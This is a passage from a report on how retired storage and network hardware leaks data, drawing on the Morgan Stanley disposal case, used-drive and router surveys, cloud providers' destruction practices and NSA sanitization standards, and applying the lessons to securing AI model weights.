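Early in the project, Triple Crown stopped working with the disposal company and began selling devices to another firm, AnythingIT of New Jersey, without telling the bank. It presented the hard drive sale as an auction, though AnythingIT was the only bidder. AnythingIT could have destroyed the data, but according to the SEC, Triple Crown never asked it to, and AnythingIT believed the drives had already been wiped. AnythingIT told the trade publisher Resource Recycling (2021) that it had only bought and resold the equipment. Triple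 Crown kept charging Morgan Stanley for wiping.

Paben reports from Morgan Stanley's court filings that AnythingIT sold the data-bearing devices to KruseCom, a Florida company that either destroyed them or sold them through an online auction site. A drive could therefore pass through three companies before reaching its final buyer, and the bank had approved only the first for this job.

Triple Crown handled about 4,900 devices. Many could not store data, but 53 were disk arrays, which contained about 1,000 hard drives in total. The company also took about 8,000 backup tapes from one of the sites.

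### The buyer in Oklahoma

On October 25, 2017, nearly a year after the project ended, an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed Morgan Stanley. He had bought hard drives online and could access the bank's data on them. The bank eventually bought them back. According to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2021), a filing by the customers who sued, Morgan Stanley first asked him to overwrite the data and later paid him about $40,000. Morgan Stanley's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Further Support* (2021) points out that he testified he had not looked at any customer's personal information.

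The bank's investigation found that the 8,000 tapes had also gone to AnythingIT. The only evidence that they were destroyed is an email from AnythingIT saying it had sent them for incineration in June 2016, under a different lot number from the one Morgan Stanley had given.

In June 2021, the bank obtained another 14 hard drives from a later buyer. Thirteen of them held a total of at least 140,000 pieces of customers' personal information. The SEC doesn't say how many drives the bank recovered overall, but says the vast majority were still missing in 2022. Customers who sued Morgan Stanley alleged that it had given 246 drives to a forensic firm for examination. If all of those came from the 53 arrays, the bank had recovered 260 of about 1,000 drives, including these 14, or roughly a quarter. Under a settlement with the customers, it paid the investigations firm Kroll to spend a year searching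 for more devices. As of October 2026, no results of Kroll's search appear to have been published.

Morgan Stanley notified about 15 million customers at the OCC's direction in July 2020, more than two and a half years after the consultant's email. The OCC also found that the bank had no adequate inventory of the customer data on the devices, which would have made it hard to narrow down whose records were missing.

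The OCC fined Morgan Stanley $60 million in October 2020, and the SEC fined it $35 million in September 2022. In 2023, the bank agreed to pay six states $6.5 million under the Florida Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2023) and similar agreements with the other states. The settlement with customers cost at least $68.2 million. Together, these payments come to about $170 million, which is 1,700 times what the bank allegedly saved by replacing IBM and about $11 for each customer it notified.

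### Branch servers with encryption switched off

The second failure involved small servers in the bank's branches, which kept fragments of recently opened documents so that staff didn't have to fetch them from a data center each time. The servers could encrypt what they stored, but Morgan Stanley didn't turn this feature on until 2018. Even then, because of a flaw in the manufacturer's software, they encrypted only new data. Older fragments remained readable until something overwrote them.

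Morgan Stanley retired about 500 of these servers in 2019. In February 2020, it realized that four were missing and discovered the encryption flaw. A wider inventory in 2021, which included servers retired before 2019, found another 38 missing. All 42 may have contained unencrypted customer information.

Paben reports that Arrow Electronics, which then ran a large equipment disposal business, oversaw the 2019 project in place of a mover. The SEC doesn't say who lost the servers, but it found that Morgan Stanley had no certificates of destruction or chain-of-custody records that would show what happened to them. The bank needed its own records even though it had hired an experienced company.

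### Where each control failed

Morgan Stanley could have noticed most of these problems before the Oklahoma buyer did.

| Control | When it failed | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor selection | Before the contract, when the bank approved a mover to handle data destruction | The bank's own 2013 assessment described trucking and storage |
| Monitoring of the contractor | When Triple Crown changed disposal companies | New database entries and certificates of destruction stopped |
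| Certificates of destruction | When the bank accepted documents without reading them | The letterhead belonged to a company it had not approved |
| Inventory by serial number | When equipment left without a reliable list of devices and their data | The bank had nothing to compare with the contractor's paperwork |
| Encryption | Years before the branch servers retired | An available security feature was off |

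Morgan Stanley reviewed Triple Crown every year, but the reviews reflected little of what the company was doing. The bank rated Triple Crown's risk "Moderate" in 2015 and 2016, then lowered the rating to "Low" in May 2017, two months after learning of problems with its records. The 2015 review noted that no independent party had assessed Triple Crown's security. The next two reviews omitted this, and both recorded that no important subcontractors were involved.

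AnythingIT issued "certificates of indemnification" confirming only that it had taken possession of the devices and accepted the risk of their loss. Anyone who read one would have seen that it didn't mention wiping, but Triple Crown emailed them to Morgan Stanley and called them certificates of destruction.

Even if everyone had followed the contract, certificates alone could not have accounted for every drive, because the original disposal company issued them only for devices it destroyed. It recorded the wiping of resold devices in its database. Without checking that database, no one could tell whether a drive with no certificate had been wiped and sold, sold with its data intact, or stolen.

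A genuine certificate can also be too vague to be useful. In 2015, the disposal company shredded about 32,000 backup tapes that Triple Crown had collected from other offices, but its certificate didn't specify the method of destruction. The bank's rules also required destruction within 24 hours of delivery and random sampling of the destroyed tapes, but neither happened.

In early 2017, Triple Crown disposed of 61 servers from Weehawken, New Jersey. Its first certificate listed the servers but not the 244 hard drives in them. Morgan Stanley asked for a new one, but the serial numbers on it did not match the bank's records. Each drive had more than one serial number, and the two companies had written down different ones. The drives no longer existed, so nobody could check their labels, and the bank had to get information from the manufacturers to confirm that the drives on the certificate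 were its own.

An owner can prevent such confusion by choosing in advance which number identifies each drive and scanning that number at removal and at destruction. It should also test some of the drives that a contractor says it has wiped. If the contractor skipped 10% of them, a random sample of 29 would have a 95% chance of including at least one unwiped drive (1 − 0.9²⁹). If the contractor had stopped wiping altogether, as in this case, testing a single drive would reveal it.

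The states' investigation concluded that adequate vendor controls and hardware inventories could have prevented both incidents. The Florida Attorney General's settlement requires Morgan Stanley to keep an inventory, with serial numbers and locations where possible, and to continue destroying equipment that holds data on site where possible. Disposal companies may not resell or donate hardware that contains customer data, and must pass the bank's security requirements on to their subcontractors. The bank must assess these companies every year and visit their sites when the risk justifies it.

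These terms would have blocked the route to the auction site. But they require only that nobody can recover the data "through generally available means". This is closer to the "clear" standard than to "purge", so it would be too weak for drives that held valuable weights.

### An AI developer in the bank's place

A developer that closes a data center or replaces thousands of servers also needs movers, disposal companies and buyers for the old equipment. If it rents the servers, their owner may choose these companies, and the developer may not know which ones they are. Like the bank's branch servers, GPU servers that cache weights on local drives are easy to leave out of an inventory.

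Losses of model weights would add up differently from losses of customer records. A leaked customer record harms mainly one person, so the total harm from a batch of lost drives depends on how many drives someone reads. Suppose a buyer has a 1% chance of reading and copying any given drive. If 1,000 lost drives each hold different customer records, the expected loss is about 1% of the records. But if 100 lost drives each hold a complete, unencrypted copy of the same model, the chance that someone gets the model is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

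Recovering half of the drives before anyone reads them would halve the expected loss of customer records, but it would reduce the chance of losing the model only from 63% to 39%. A developer that recovered 99 of the 100 drives could still have lost the whole model if someone had copied the last one. Recovery is therefore a much weaker remedy for weights than for customer records, and it matters more to prevent even a single readable drive from leaving.

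Each of Morgan Stanley's arrays split its data across several drives, and according to the SEC, reading the data required most of those drives in the correct order. Separating the drives could therefore have reduced the danger, so the bank's policy advised against transporting several drives from one array together unless the transport was secure. But the movers took the drives away still in their shelves, and AnythingIT sold shelves with the drives inside. The arrays averaged about 19 drives each, so the buyer of a complete shelf could have received everything needed to reassemble its data. Separating drives would also help an AI developer whose storage system splits a model across them, but not one whose local SSDs each hold the whole model.

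Morgan Stanley argued in court that nobody had targeted its customers' data and that the plaintiffs had found no evidence of misuse. It said the plaintiffs' forensic expert had needed specialized equipment and considerable effort to find personal information on a recovered device, and that a random buyer would have had no reason to try. The plaintiffs disputed this and described cases of identity theft, but the parties settled before a court decided whether the lost drives had caused the thefts.

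The bank's argument is reasonable when the buyer of a used drive doesn't know where it came from. It is much less reassuring for weights, because a capable thief might follow a developer's equipment through the resale market to find them. Labels naming the developer would make this easier, and the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* alleges that some of the bank's equipment went on sale with labels that identified Morgan Stanley as its source.

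Morgan Stanley's settlement paid for fraud monitoring, and customers can freeze their credit or watch their accounts, but an AI developer can't disable stolen weights.

A developer might also never learn of a loss. The plaintiffs alleged that at least twenty entities, some in foreign countries known for cybercrime, had bought unencrypted equipment containing customer data. Morgan Stanley learned of the problem when one buyer wrote to it, and its customers found out because a regulator intervened. The rules the SEC enforced protect customer records and consumer reports, so they would not cover a drive that held only model weights.

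## Data found on second-hand drives and network equipment

Morgan Stanley's drives were discovered by chance, but since 2003 researchers and companies have deliberately bought used equipment to check how often it still holds data. Schneider and colleagues did the most recent careful survey, of recycled chips in new USB sticks, and found old data on 6% of the cheap ones. According to Schneider, in the first stage one research group ordered 500 sticks from ten suppliers in batches of 50, at $2 to $4 each, without telling the suppliers about the tests.

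This survey provides little evidence about servers, because many of the sticks contain chips designed for phones and similar devices. Schneider thinks the recycled chips more likely came from discarded appliances, such as phones and smart TVs. Surveys of used drives are more relevant to data centers, though most are older or less rigorous.

### Different leak rates from one survey

The best-known survey is "Remembrance of Data Passed" (2003) by Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat, then graduate students at MIT. They bought 158 used hard drives from eBay, computer stores, salvage companies and swap meets, according to Accounting Today's *Your Love Letters on EBay*. Lawrence Journal-World's *Discarded drives create privacy concerns* reports that 129 drives worked, 69 had recoverable files and 49 contained significant personal information. One drive, which its owner hadn't formatted, held a year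 of transactions from a cash machine in Illinois. MIT News reports that the drives held more than 5,000 credit card numbers in total and that only 12 drives had been properly sanitized.

The share of drives that "leaked" depends on what one counts.

| What counts as a leak | Drives | Share of the 158 bought | Share of the 129 that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant personal information | 49 | 31% | 38% |
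| Any recoverable file | 69 | 44% | 53% |
| Any old data | 117 | 74% | 91% |

The last row is partly an inference. Accounting Today reports that 74% of the drives contained old data. That is 117 of 158, which matches the number of working drives minus the 12 sanitized ones. Schneider's later citation gives the total as 83 drives, which would raise the share with the most serious data to 59%.

About 36% of the drives had been freshly formatted but still held old data. Formatting usually writes a new index and leaves most of a hard disk's contents in place, so a formatted disk can look empty to its seller. Garfinkel (2006) later noted that the survey had not determined why the data was left behind, so the survey can't distinguish owners who tried to erase their drives from those who never tried.

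### Surveys by companies with something to sell

Blancco (2019), an erasure software company, reported finding sensitive data on 42% of 159 used drives and personally identifiable information on 15%. Its partner Ontrack, a data recovery company, examined the drives. According to Resource Recycling, Blancco's staff bought the hard disks and SSDs on eBay in the United States, Britain, Germany and Finland, choosing them at random but excluding any wiped with Blancco's own software.

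That exclusion raises the rate because it removes drives that were probably clean. If the staff had included 20 such drives and all were clean, the rate would have been 37%. "Sensitive" may also be too strong a word. Recycling Today's *Blancco Ontrack study examines hard drive data* says that Ontrack found data on 66 drives and personal information on 25 of those. The other 41 may have held business secrets or nothing of value.

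Blancco's results also vary by more than chance would explain. In Fortune's *People Leave a Scary Amount of Data on Hard Drives Before Selling* (2016), the company reported leftover personal or confidential data on 78% of 200 drives from eBay and Craigslist. Its 2019 figure was 42%. At these sample sizes, chance accounts for about 6 percentage points either way in the 2016 figure and 8 in the 2019 one, far less than the difference between them. Either sellers became much more careful in under three years, or Blancco chose and counted drives differently.

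Secure Data Recovery, which sells file recovery, bought 100 hard disks. TechRadar's *Millions of deleted files recovered in hard drives purchased online* reports that the company recovered data from 35 and found 34 sanitized, 30 damaged and only one encrypted. It didn't try to repair the damaged disks, though it thought many were salvageable, so the true share with recoverable data is between 35% and about 65%.

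A student project suggests that the sponsors did not invent the problem. James Conacher of Abertay University bought 100 used USB drives and SSDs and examined them with publicly available tools. According to TechRadar's *Here's why you should never sell used USB drives or SSDs*, he recovered every file from 42 of them and some files from another 26. Of the 100 drives, 98 had appeared empty, including at least 66 of the 68 with recoverable data.

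Ordinary buyers rarely examine used drives closely. *Security and Privacy with Second-Hand Storage Devices*, a peer-reviewed survey of customers of a Swiss online marketplace, found no buyer who had used forensic techniques. Huguenin and Işik (2024) add in *Security and Privacy with Second-Hand Electronic Devices* that nearly a third of the buyers never checked for data and 70% formatted the device. Most leftover files on used drives probably disappear unread. Someone who buys a used AI server to run models poses a greater risk, because they would recognize a file of weights and own the hardware to use it.

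### ESET's used routers

Routers direct traffic between networks and don't store ordinary files, so owners easily overlook them at disposal. In 2022, the security company ESET bought some used routers for a test laboratory and found that the first to arrive still held the settings of a well-known Silicon Valley software company. ESET then bought more, for a total of 18. *How I (could've) stolen your corporate secrets for $100* (Camp, 2023) describes what the routers contained.

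The sample consisted of 11 Juniper, four Cisco and three Fortinet devices of the kind companies use at the core of their networks. Such devices sold for about $50 to $150. One was dead, and two had served as a pair with the same settings, which left 16 separate networks. The researchers used only standard commands and the manufacturers' own utilities, and never opened a case. They extracted a complete configuration from nine of the 16 (56%) and only network addresses from two. The other five had been wiped.

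A router's configuration is the list of settings that controls which connections it trusts and where it sends traffic. All nine configurations identified the former owner.

| What the configuration held | Networks, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Connection details for particular applications | 8 |
| Keys or hashes that routers use to authenticate each other | 8 |
| Hash of the main administrator's password | 8 |
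| Credentials for a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted route into a private network | 7 |
| Credentials for joining other networks as a trusted party | 4 |
| Data allowing outside companies to connect | 3 |
| Customer data | 2 |

The former owners included a data center company, a firm that managed technology for financial companies, and two businesses with more than 10,000 employees. Camp found no clear link between an owner's size and the quality of its security settings. Some owners had paid to have their devices shredded and were surprised to learn that the devices still existed. Another said its router had been stolen, but ESET could not confirm this.

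Warning the owners was difficult. The software company had several people analyzing the report within a couple of hours, late on a Friday, but three other organizations had not answered after months of attempts. Someone who finds keys and tries to report them may therefore not reach anyone who will change them.

### A stolen key and a stolen shard

A thief with one shard lacks most of the model, but a network key may let the thief reach storage that contains the whole model, the training code and, later, the next model. The thief can also use the key remotely and choose what to copy, rather than being limited to what was left on a discarded part.

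How much access a router's secrets give depends on their type. In IPsec, a common method of encrypting traffic between sites, the routers at the two ends prove their identity with a shared secret or a certificate and then agree on a temporary key for the traffic. Someone who has the shared secret can pose as one of the routers but usually can't read traffic recorded earlier, because the shared secret alone doesn't reveal the old temporary keys.

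A password hash takes more work to use, because the thief has to guess passwords, compute the hash of each one and look for a match. At a billion guesses per second, trying every password of eight lowercase letters takes about three and a half minutes. For 16 random letters and digits, the same search would take more than a trillion years. The danger from the eight leaked administrator hashes therefore depended on how strong a password each owner had chosen. Camp judged some of the passwords crackable.

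An attacker with a working credential would still face other obstacles. The other router may accept connections only from known addresses, the storage system should require its own credentials, and copying a terabyte over the network may set off an alarm. ESET never connected the routers to a network, so it showed that the secrets were present but didn't test whether they still worked. Criminals do pay for this kind of access, though. WeLiveSecurity's *Discarded not destroyed old routers reveal corporate secrets* (2023) cites research by KELA, a company that monitors cybercrime, putting the average price of access credentials for a corporate network at around $2,800, slightly more than the $2,700 that all 18 routers would have cost at $150 each.

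For weight security, a leaked router key is less damaging than a readable drive holding the whole model, but probably more damaging than one holding a single shard. The key is also more useful to a patient attacker than to an opportunist, because most of the work comes after buying the router.

### Replacing keys at retirement

A network's owner can make keys leaked from a router useless by replacing them, but nobody can do the same for leaked model weights. Replacing the keys protects the network even if wiping the router fails, the contractor lies about wiping it, or a thief takes it from a shelf.

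Staff do this work on the equipment that stays behind, so the old router doesn't need to function. They give the replacement router its own keys, move the connections to it, and delete the old router's keys from every device that trusted them. They also change any administrator password the old router stored, then try the old credentials to confirm that they no longer work. ESET's dead router might have started again with a new power supply, and its owner could not have wiped it through its console, but replacing the keys would still have protected the network from anyone who recovered the old ones.

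Changing keys on a schedule helps less than it seems to. If a company changes a key every *N* days and retires a router at a random point in that cycle, the chance that the key still works *d* days later is 1 − *d*/*N*, as long as *d* is less than *N*. For a router that takes 60 days to reach a buyer, the chance is 33% with a 90-day schedule and 84% with a yearly one. Camp thought that many of the keys on ESET's routers, such as those linking one site to another, probably changed rarely if ever. Replacing a router's keys on the day it is retired brings the chance to zero, provided staff find every place that accepts the old keys.

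Shared keys make it harder to retire a router safely, as they do for servers and drives, because the owner must then change the key on every other router that uses it. Four of the nine configurations also held credentials that other organizations' networks would trust, and only those organizations can revoke them. Some of the devices ESET bought came from two technology providers that managed networks for hundreds of clients. An AI developer that uses such a provider could have its keys on a router it never owned, so its contract should require the provider to tell it when a router is retired.

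An owner that learns of a lost router two years later can still change the keys that day and stop further access, though it can't recover anything a thief has already copied. The router's network map, administrator names and list of applications don't give an attacker access, but they help with planning and stay accurate until the network changes.

### From auction sites to an AI operator

ESET's 56% comes from 16 networks. Even if the company had sampled used corporate routers at random, the true share could be anywhere between about 30% and 80%. The sample shows that the problem is common in that market, but it is far too small to estimate a rate for any one kind of owner.

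The main problem with these surveys is that they count only equipment that someone sold, and a larger sample would not fix this. Suppose an operator retires 10,000 drives and shreds 9,900, but the other 100 end up with a dealer. If 42 of those 100 hold data, a survey of the dealer's stock would find a leak rate of 42%, while the operator's own rate is 0.42%. An operator that shreds everything never appears in a survey.

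Most of the sellers are also unlike a large AI company. Secure Data Recovery found one encrypted disk in 100, whereas an operator that encrypts every drive and keeps the keys elsewhere should leave almost no data that such a test could recover. None of the drive surveys counted model weights, and a drive with one recoverable photograph could raise the leak rate as much as a drive full of trade secrets.

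Some of the causes also apply to hardware that holds model weights, though the percentages don't. People mistake formatting for erasure or assume that drives are empty when they aren't, and contractors fail to do what their customers paid for. Huguenin and Işik report heavy reliance on vendors' wiping certificates and very little independent checking, though this rests on a single pilot interview with corporate IT management. Such failures tend to affect whole batches, as they did at Morgan Stanley. An operator with an average leak rate of 0.1% might lose one drive in every thousand, or it might lose none for years and then several hundred in one badly run closure, which is enough to leak the weights.

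An operator can measure the share of its own retired devices that still hold data, instead of relying on someone else's figure, by making random checks like those that would have exposed Morgan Stanley's contractor. If 300 randomly chosen devices all turn out clean, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce that result only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

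### The resale of AI servers

The surveys don't cover used GPU servers, which are worth far more than used routers or office computers. So far only HOBI, the disposal company, claims that owners are now retiring these servers in large numbers. An owner may sell a retired server to a broker or give it to a disposal company for a share of the proceeds, an arrangement Morgan Stanley used. A developer that leases its servers must return them, and the leasing company decides who gets them next.

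Leaving the drives in a server adds little to its price. Reuters reported a price in China of about $418,000 for a server with eight B200 GPUs. Removing eight local SSDs, at an assumed $2,000 each, would lower its value by $16,000, or about 4%. For a used server at a quarter of that price, the loss would be about 15%. These figures are only illustrative, since the Chinese price isn't a resale price. Convenience may be a stronger reason to leave the drives in, because a server without them needs parts and labor before a buyer can test it.

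People can also miss drives if they don't know where a machine stores data. Crawford (2021) reports hearsay about a server that someone "sanitized" and sold with several drives still inside, because the manufacturer had put extra drive bays at the back. Checking the removed drives against the server's inventory of serial numbers would catch this mistake. Crawford also describes organizations that returned photocopiers to leasing companies for years without realizing that the machines stored copies of documents.

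Network switches sold with the servers can also store data in hidden places. *Switch Storage Device Secure Erase*, a manual from the data-center switch maker Arista, warns that some models record console output on a separate storage device. The manual describes this output as sensitive and says that the secure erase command does not cover it. An operator could run the command successfully and still sell a switch with a log of what its administrators saw on the console. To prevent this, the operator would have to remove or destroy the separate storage device and replace any password or key that might have appeared in the log.

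## Destroying hardware on site at cloud data centers

When an operator destroys a drive in the data center where it was used, the drive never passes through a carrier, repair depot or auction site. The three largest cloud companies, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, have each publicly outlined how they retire drives. Many AI developers rent servers from these companies, so the cloud company's staff often decide what happens to a drive that held a developer's weights.

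### How Google, AWS and Microsoft retire drives

Google tracks all equipment by barcode from purchase to destruction, and uses metal detectors and cameras to catch anyone taking hardware out without permission. For nearly two decades, authorized staff wrote zeros over each retired hard drive and then checked in several steps that no data remained. If they couldn't erase a drive, they stored it securely until they could destroy it. A crusher bent the drive, and a shredder then broke it into small pieces.

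Google began changing this procedure in November 2025. In *The future of media sanitization at Google*, Pescitelli (2025) explains that overwriting is no longer sustainable for today's large, complex drives. Overwriting a 30 TB hard disk once at 250 MB per second takes about 33 hours, and reading it back to check takes just as long. Google is moving to cryptographic erasure, which destroys the encryption keys instead of overwriting the data and takes almost no time. Pescitelli, who directs information security for Google's data centers, says that mechanisms independent of the deletion process verify that the keys are deleted, but he doesn't say that anyone outside Google runs them.

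The new method depends on Google having encrypted everything on the drive. According to Pescitelli, several layers of encryption protect all user data by default. That should include weights stored by a developer that rents Google's servers, but it is less clear whether the default covers the weights of Google's own models.

AWS gives less detail about its methods. According to AWS's *Data Center Controls*, staff scan each asset after purchase and record its owner, location, status and maintenance. AWS treats storage devices that hold customer data as critical throughout their lives and keeps them under its control until it has retired them using techniques from NIST SP 800-88. Those techniques include clear, purge and destroy, so readers can't tell whether AWS shreds a given drive or only erases it. Keeping a drive under "control" also doesn't necessarily mean keeping it in the building.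 Under NIST's 2025 draft, an owner can keep control of a drive at an outside repair firm through a confidentiality contract.

Microsoft has the clearest rule for failed drives. Its *Data destruction overview* says that staff audit failed data-bearing devices and destroy them on the data center campus. If staff can't clear a device, they degauss it, punch it with a multi-pin machine or destroy it by other means. Microsoft's own personnel maintain the chain of custody throughout. Microsoft says in a separate description of its media handling that it keeps storage media in rooms with access controls and video surveillance, and that only authorized personnel may transport them.

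However, Microsoft has also stated that it securely erases or destroys a failed disk drive before returning it to the manufacturer for replacement or repair. Under that rule, a failed drive can leave the site intact if staff have erased it. The two statements may apply to different services or date from different years. A developer that rents from Microsoft should ask which one covers its servers.

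Outside checks on these procedures are limited. AWS says third-party auditors verify its procedures and may test media disposal, depending on the certification program. Neither Pescitelli's article nor Microsoft's overview describes an outside check, though Microsoft keeps records of erasure and destruction that an auditor could examine. An auditor could confirm that staff followed the procedure without testing whether an erased drive still holds data.

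On-site destruction is not available everywhere. Some developers own their servers but rent space for them from a colocation company such as Equinix. Equinix offers a shredding service, but the shredding happens at an outside facility. Its engineers check the equipment against the customer's inventory and send it there in GPS-tracked trucks with tamper-proof seals. Customers must wipe all drives before collection, which is impossible for a dead drive.

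### Which methods work on disks, flash and DRAM

Degaussing doesn't work on flash, as the 2011 tests found, and it no longer works on every hard disk. Some newer disks use heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), in which a laser warms each spot before the disk writes to it. The magnetic material resists change when cool, so it also resists a degausser.

Crushing makes a drive inoperable, but the platters or flash chips may survive. Microsoft's multi-pin punch pushes pins through a circuit board, which should destroy the data on every chip a pin breaks. If the pins miss a chip, someone may still be able to read it. Fukami et al. (2017) describe earlier forensic work that reverse-engineered drive controllers to read the data on flash chips.

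A shredder cuts a drive into strips or chunks, while a disintegrator keeps cutting until the pieces are small enough to fall through a screen. Incineration at a high enough temperature destroys any kind of storage medium, but few data centers could run a furnace on site.

The strictest public rules come from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Its *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026), also known as Policy Manual 9-12, applies to the agency's staff and contractors. The manual defines sanitization as preventing data recovery by any known technique, and requires the process to leave the device inoperable. Overwriting a drive or destroying its encryption keys therefore never counts as sanitization.

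| Medium | Methods the NSA accepts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary hard disk | Degauss and then bend the platters; disintegrate; burn above 670 °C |
| Heat-assisted hard disk | Burn above 670 °C |
| Hard disk that also contains flash | Disintegrate; burn above 670 °C; or separate the circuit board and treat each part by its own rule |
| Magnetic tape | Degauss; disintegrate to about 2 mm; burn above 650 °C |
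| SSD or other flash | Disintegrate; burn above 500 °C |
| DRAM and SRAM | Remove all power for 60 minutes; disintegrate; burn above 500 °C |

The NSA's lists of approved equipment may add other methods. Machines for disintegrating drives must also come from those lists.

Staff can easily choose the wrong row of this table. The NSA warns that data-center hard disks made after 2012 may also contain flash, and that those made after 2020 may be heat-assisted. An operator that still degausses and bends every hard disk, which was once sufficient, could leave readable data on both newer types. Some hard disks and SSDs look identical at first glance, so staff have to check the model number. Heat-assisted disks also carry a laser warning on the label.

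The one-hour rule for DRAM agrees with the cold-boot experiments, in which every uncooled module lost its data within minutes. The hour starts only after staff have removed both the main power and any backup batteries. The NSA also tells staff to hold down the power button after unplugging the equipment, which drains the capacitors. The rule doesn't apply to memory that keeps its contents without power, even if its name includes "RAM".

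### The two-millimeter limit

The 2026 manual doesn't give a particle size for solid-state devices. The limit comes from the NSA's test for disintegrators, which requires pieces with a maximum edge of 2 mm (NSA, 2020). The machine has to run for an hour and destroy at least 100 devices from several manufacturers. It may jam up to three times, as long as the operator can clear each jam within five minutes. A machine that passes can be used to destroy devices that hold Top Secret data.

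At that speed, one machine would need a little over an hour to destroy a year's dead SSDs from a site with 100,000 GPUs, estimated earlier at 115. If the site retired all its local SSDs, eight in each of its 12,500 servers, the machine would need 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks.

A 2 mm by 2 mm piece of flash that stores 15 gigabits per square millimeter holds 60 gigabits, or 7.5 GB. Newer flash is much denser. Kioxia's *Development of a 10th Generation 2Tb 4b/cell BiCS FLASH™ product* (2026) gives 37.6 gigabits per square millimeter for a chip developed with Sandisk, so a piece of the same size would hold 18.8 GB. That is nearly 2% of a 1 TB model, or enough space for almost 600 million keys.

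Kioxia (2026) unveiled its 332-layer flash in August, so drives retiring now contain older flash. Tom's Hardware's *Kioxia's new 10th gen 332-layer 4.8 GB/s 3D NAND flash* lists densities of about 17 to 23 gigabits per square millimeter for earlier products, or 8.5 to 11.5 GB per 4-square-millimeter piece. Drives with the denser flash may stay in service for years, but an operator buying a disintegrator today should still plan for them.

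The amount could be larger because manufacturers stack several pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. A package with 16 dies may be only about a millimeter thick, so a piece containing all 16 could meet the 2 mm limit and hold about 300 GB at Kioxia's density. This is a worst case, since the blades would probably separate or shatter the dies.

The controller scatters a model's files across the flash, so one piece would hold fragments from many parts of the model. The 7.68 TB drive from earlier sections, which contains 8.8 TB of flash, would produce about 470 single-layer pieces. The NSA advises processing devices in bulk and mixing the debris. Destroying 100 of these drives together would leave a thief about 47,000 pieces of memory to sort through, mixed with ground-up plastic and circuit board.

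### Can anyone read such a piece?

As of October 2026, a search found no published case of anyone reading data from a 2 mm piece of modern flash. The best analysis of how small the pieces need to be, Swanson's *Destroying Flash Memory-Based Storage Devices*, dates from 2011. It considers three kinds of attacker but doesn't test whether data can be recovered from the pieces.

An attacker with a good electronics laboratory can read any chip whose package is intact. The smallest standard package that Swanson lists is 10 mm square, so breaking the hardware into pieces smaller than that would stop this attacker. A more sophisticated attacker can remove a die from a broken package and attach new wires to it, so the owner has to break the die itself.

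Against an attacker with almost unlimited money and time, Swanson assumes that any page of flash that survives whole is readable. Pieces should therefore hold at most half a page. If a page has *b* bits and the chip's smallest features are *F* wide, the largest safe piece is

*L* = *b* × 2*F*

A 16 KB page has 131,072 bits. With 20-nanometer features, *L* is about 5.2 mm, so the NSA's 2 mm limit is strict enough. With a 2 KB page, *L* is only about 0.6 mm, and 2 mm pieces would be too big. Swanson expected features to shrink to 8 nanometers by 2022, but manufacturers began stacking cells in layers instead, so his table doesn't apply directly to current chips.

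His rule also does little to protect keys. In the layout he describes, neighboring bits of a page are 4*F* apart, so a 256-bit key on a 20-nanometer chip is about 0.02 mm long. That is a hundredth of the NSA's limit, so almost every key would survive disintegration in one piece, protected by the difficulty of finding and reading it.

*World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM* (Skorobogatov and Vertal, August 2026) provides the closest practical evidence. It describes how researchers recovered the contents of a burned-out memory chip from a van's airbag controller. An electrical surge had melted some of the chip's wiring and left visible holes in its package, so no ordinary reader could communicate with it. The researchers opened the chip and used an electron microscope to image the electric charge in its memory cells. To learn which cell held which bit, they had first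 written known data to two blank chips of the same type and imaged those. They recovered every bit, even though the damage was only a few hundred micrometers from the memory.

This shows that a burned or electrically dead chip isn't necessarily safe to throw away. But this chip's memory area was undamaged, so the result isn't evidence that someone could read fragments from a disintegrator. The chip held just 16 KB. If imaging that much took a day, one microscope would need about 3,000 years for 18.8 GB. A state laboratory might have many microscopes and faster methods, but modern flash is also harder to image. Kioxia's chip has 332 layers, most of them buried, and each cell stores four bits as one of 16 charge levels. If the drive encrypted its data, the attacker would also need the key.

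The NSA's limit on the size of the pieces therefore looks safe against any publicly known method of recovering data. But the agency tests disintegrators by the size of the pieces they produce, not by whether anyone can read data from them, and each generation of flash fits more data on a piece of the same size.

### Shredding or reuse

Supporters of shredding have evidence that drives can't always be trusted to erase themselves. One drive in the 2011 tests reported a successful erase but kept all its data, and some self-encrypting drives had faults that nobody noticed for years. Cigent's *Verified Storage Device Sanitization as a Reliable Alternative to Device Destruction* traces the NSA's policy to studies in which standard erase commands gave inconsistent results. After shredding, staff can see whether the drive is in pieces without having to trust its firmware.

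The Circular Drive Initiative, an industry group that promotes drive reuse, says verified erasure is as safe as shredding and avoids waste. Cigent, which sells data security products, agrees. Google's new procedure follows this approach. Under its old method, Google destroyed what Pescitelli calls a significant number of devices each year. He says Google can now reuse more drives and recover rare-earth materials, such as the neodymium in drive magnets.

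Few figures are available on either shredding or erasure. Ranganathan Srikanth, a data scientist at Microsoft, has said that two million hard disks were shredded in 2022, though it isn't clear whether all of them were Microsoft's. The disposal company Iron Mountain says it erases 95% to 98% of drives with software and physically destroys the rest. If the same rates applied to those two million disks, all but 40,000 to 100,000 could have been erased and reused. This is probably too optimistic, since some of the disks must have been worn out or too small to be worth reusing.

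Both sides destroy drives that visibly fail to erase. They disagree about drives that seem erased but still hold data. Iron Mountain says that independent forensic laboratories have never found data on a device its software wiped. That is encouraging, but testing can't easily rule out rare failures. As calculated earlier, 300 clean devices are enough to show a failure rate below 1%. To show that fewer than one drive in 10,000 keeps its data, a laboratory would have to take apart about 30,000 drives and find no data on any of them.

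Even that rate might be too high for weights, because an operator that sold 100,000 drives would release about ten readable ones, and any of them might hold a whole model. Deleting encryption keys that were never stored on the drives, as Google may be doing, reduces this risk, but a mistake at the key server could affect thousands of drives at once.

Reusing drives internally would avoid much of this dispute, because most of the environmental benefit comes from using a drive for longer, regardless of who owns it. A large operator could erase a drive, move it to a less demanding job in one of its own buildings and shred it when it wears out. The operator would lose the income from selling the drive, but any data that survived a faulty erasure would stay on its premises. Smaller operators may not have enough other work for old drives.

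### The cost of destroying GPUs

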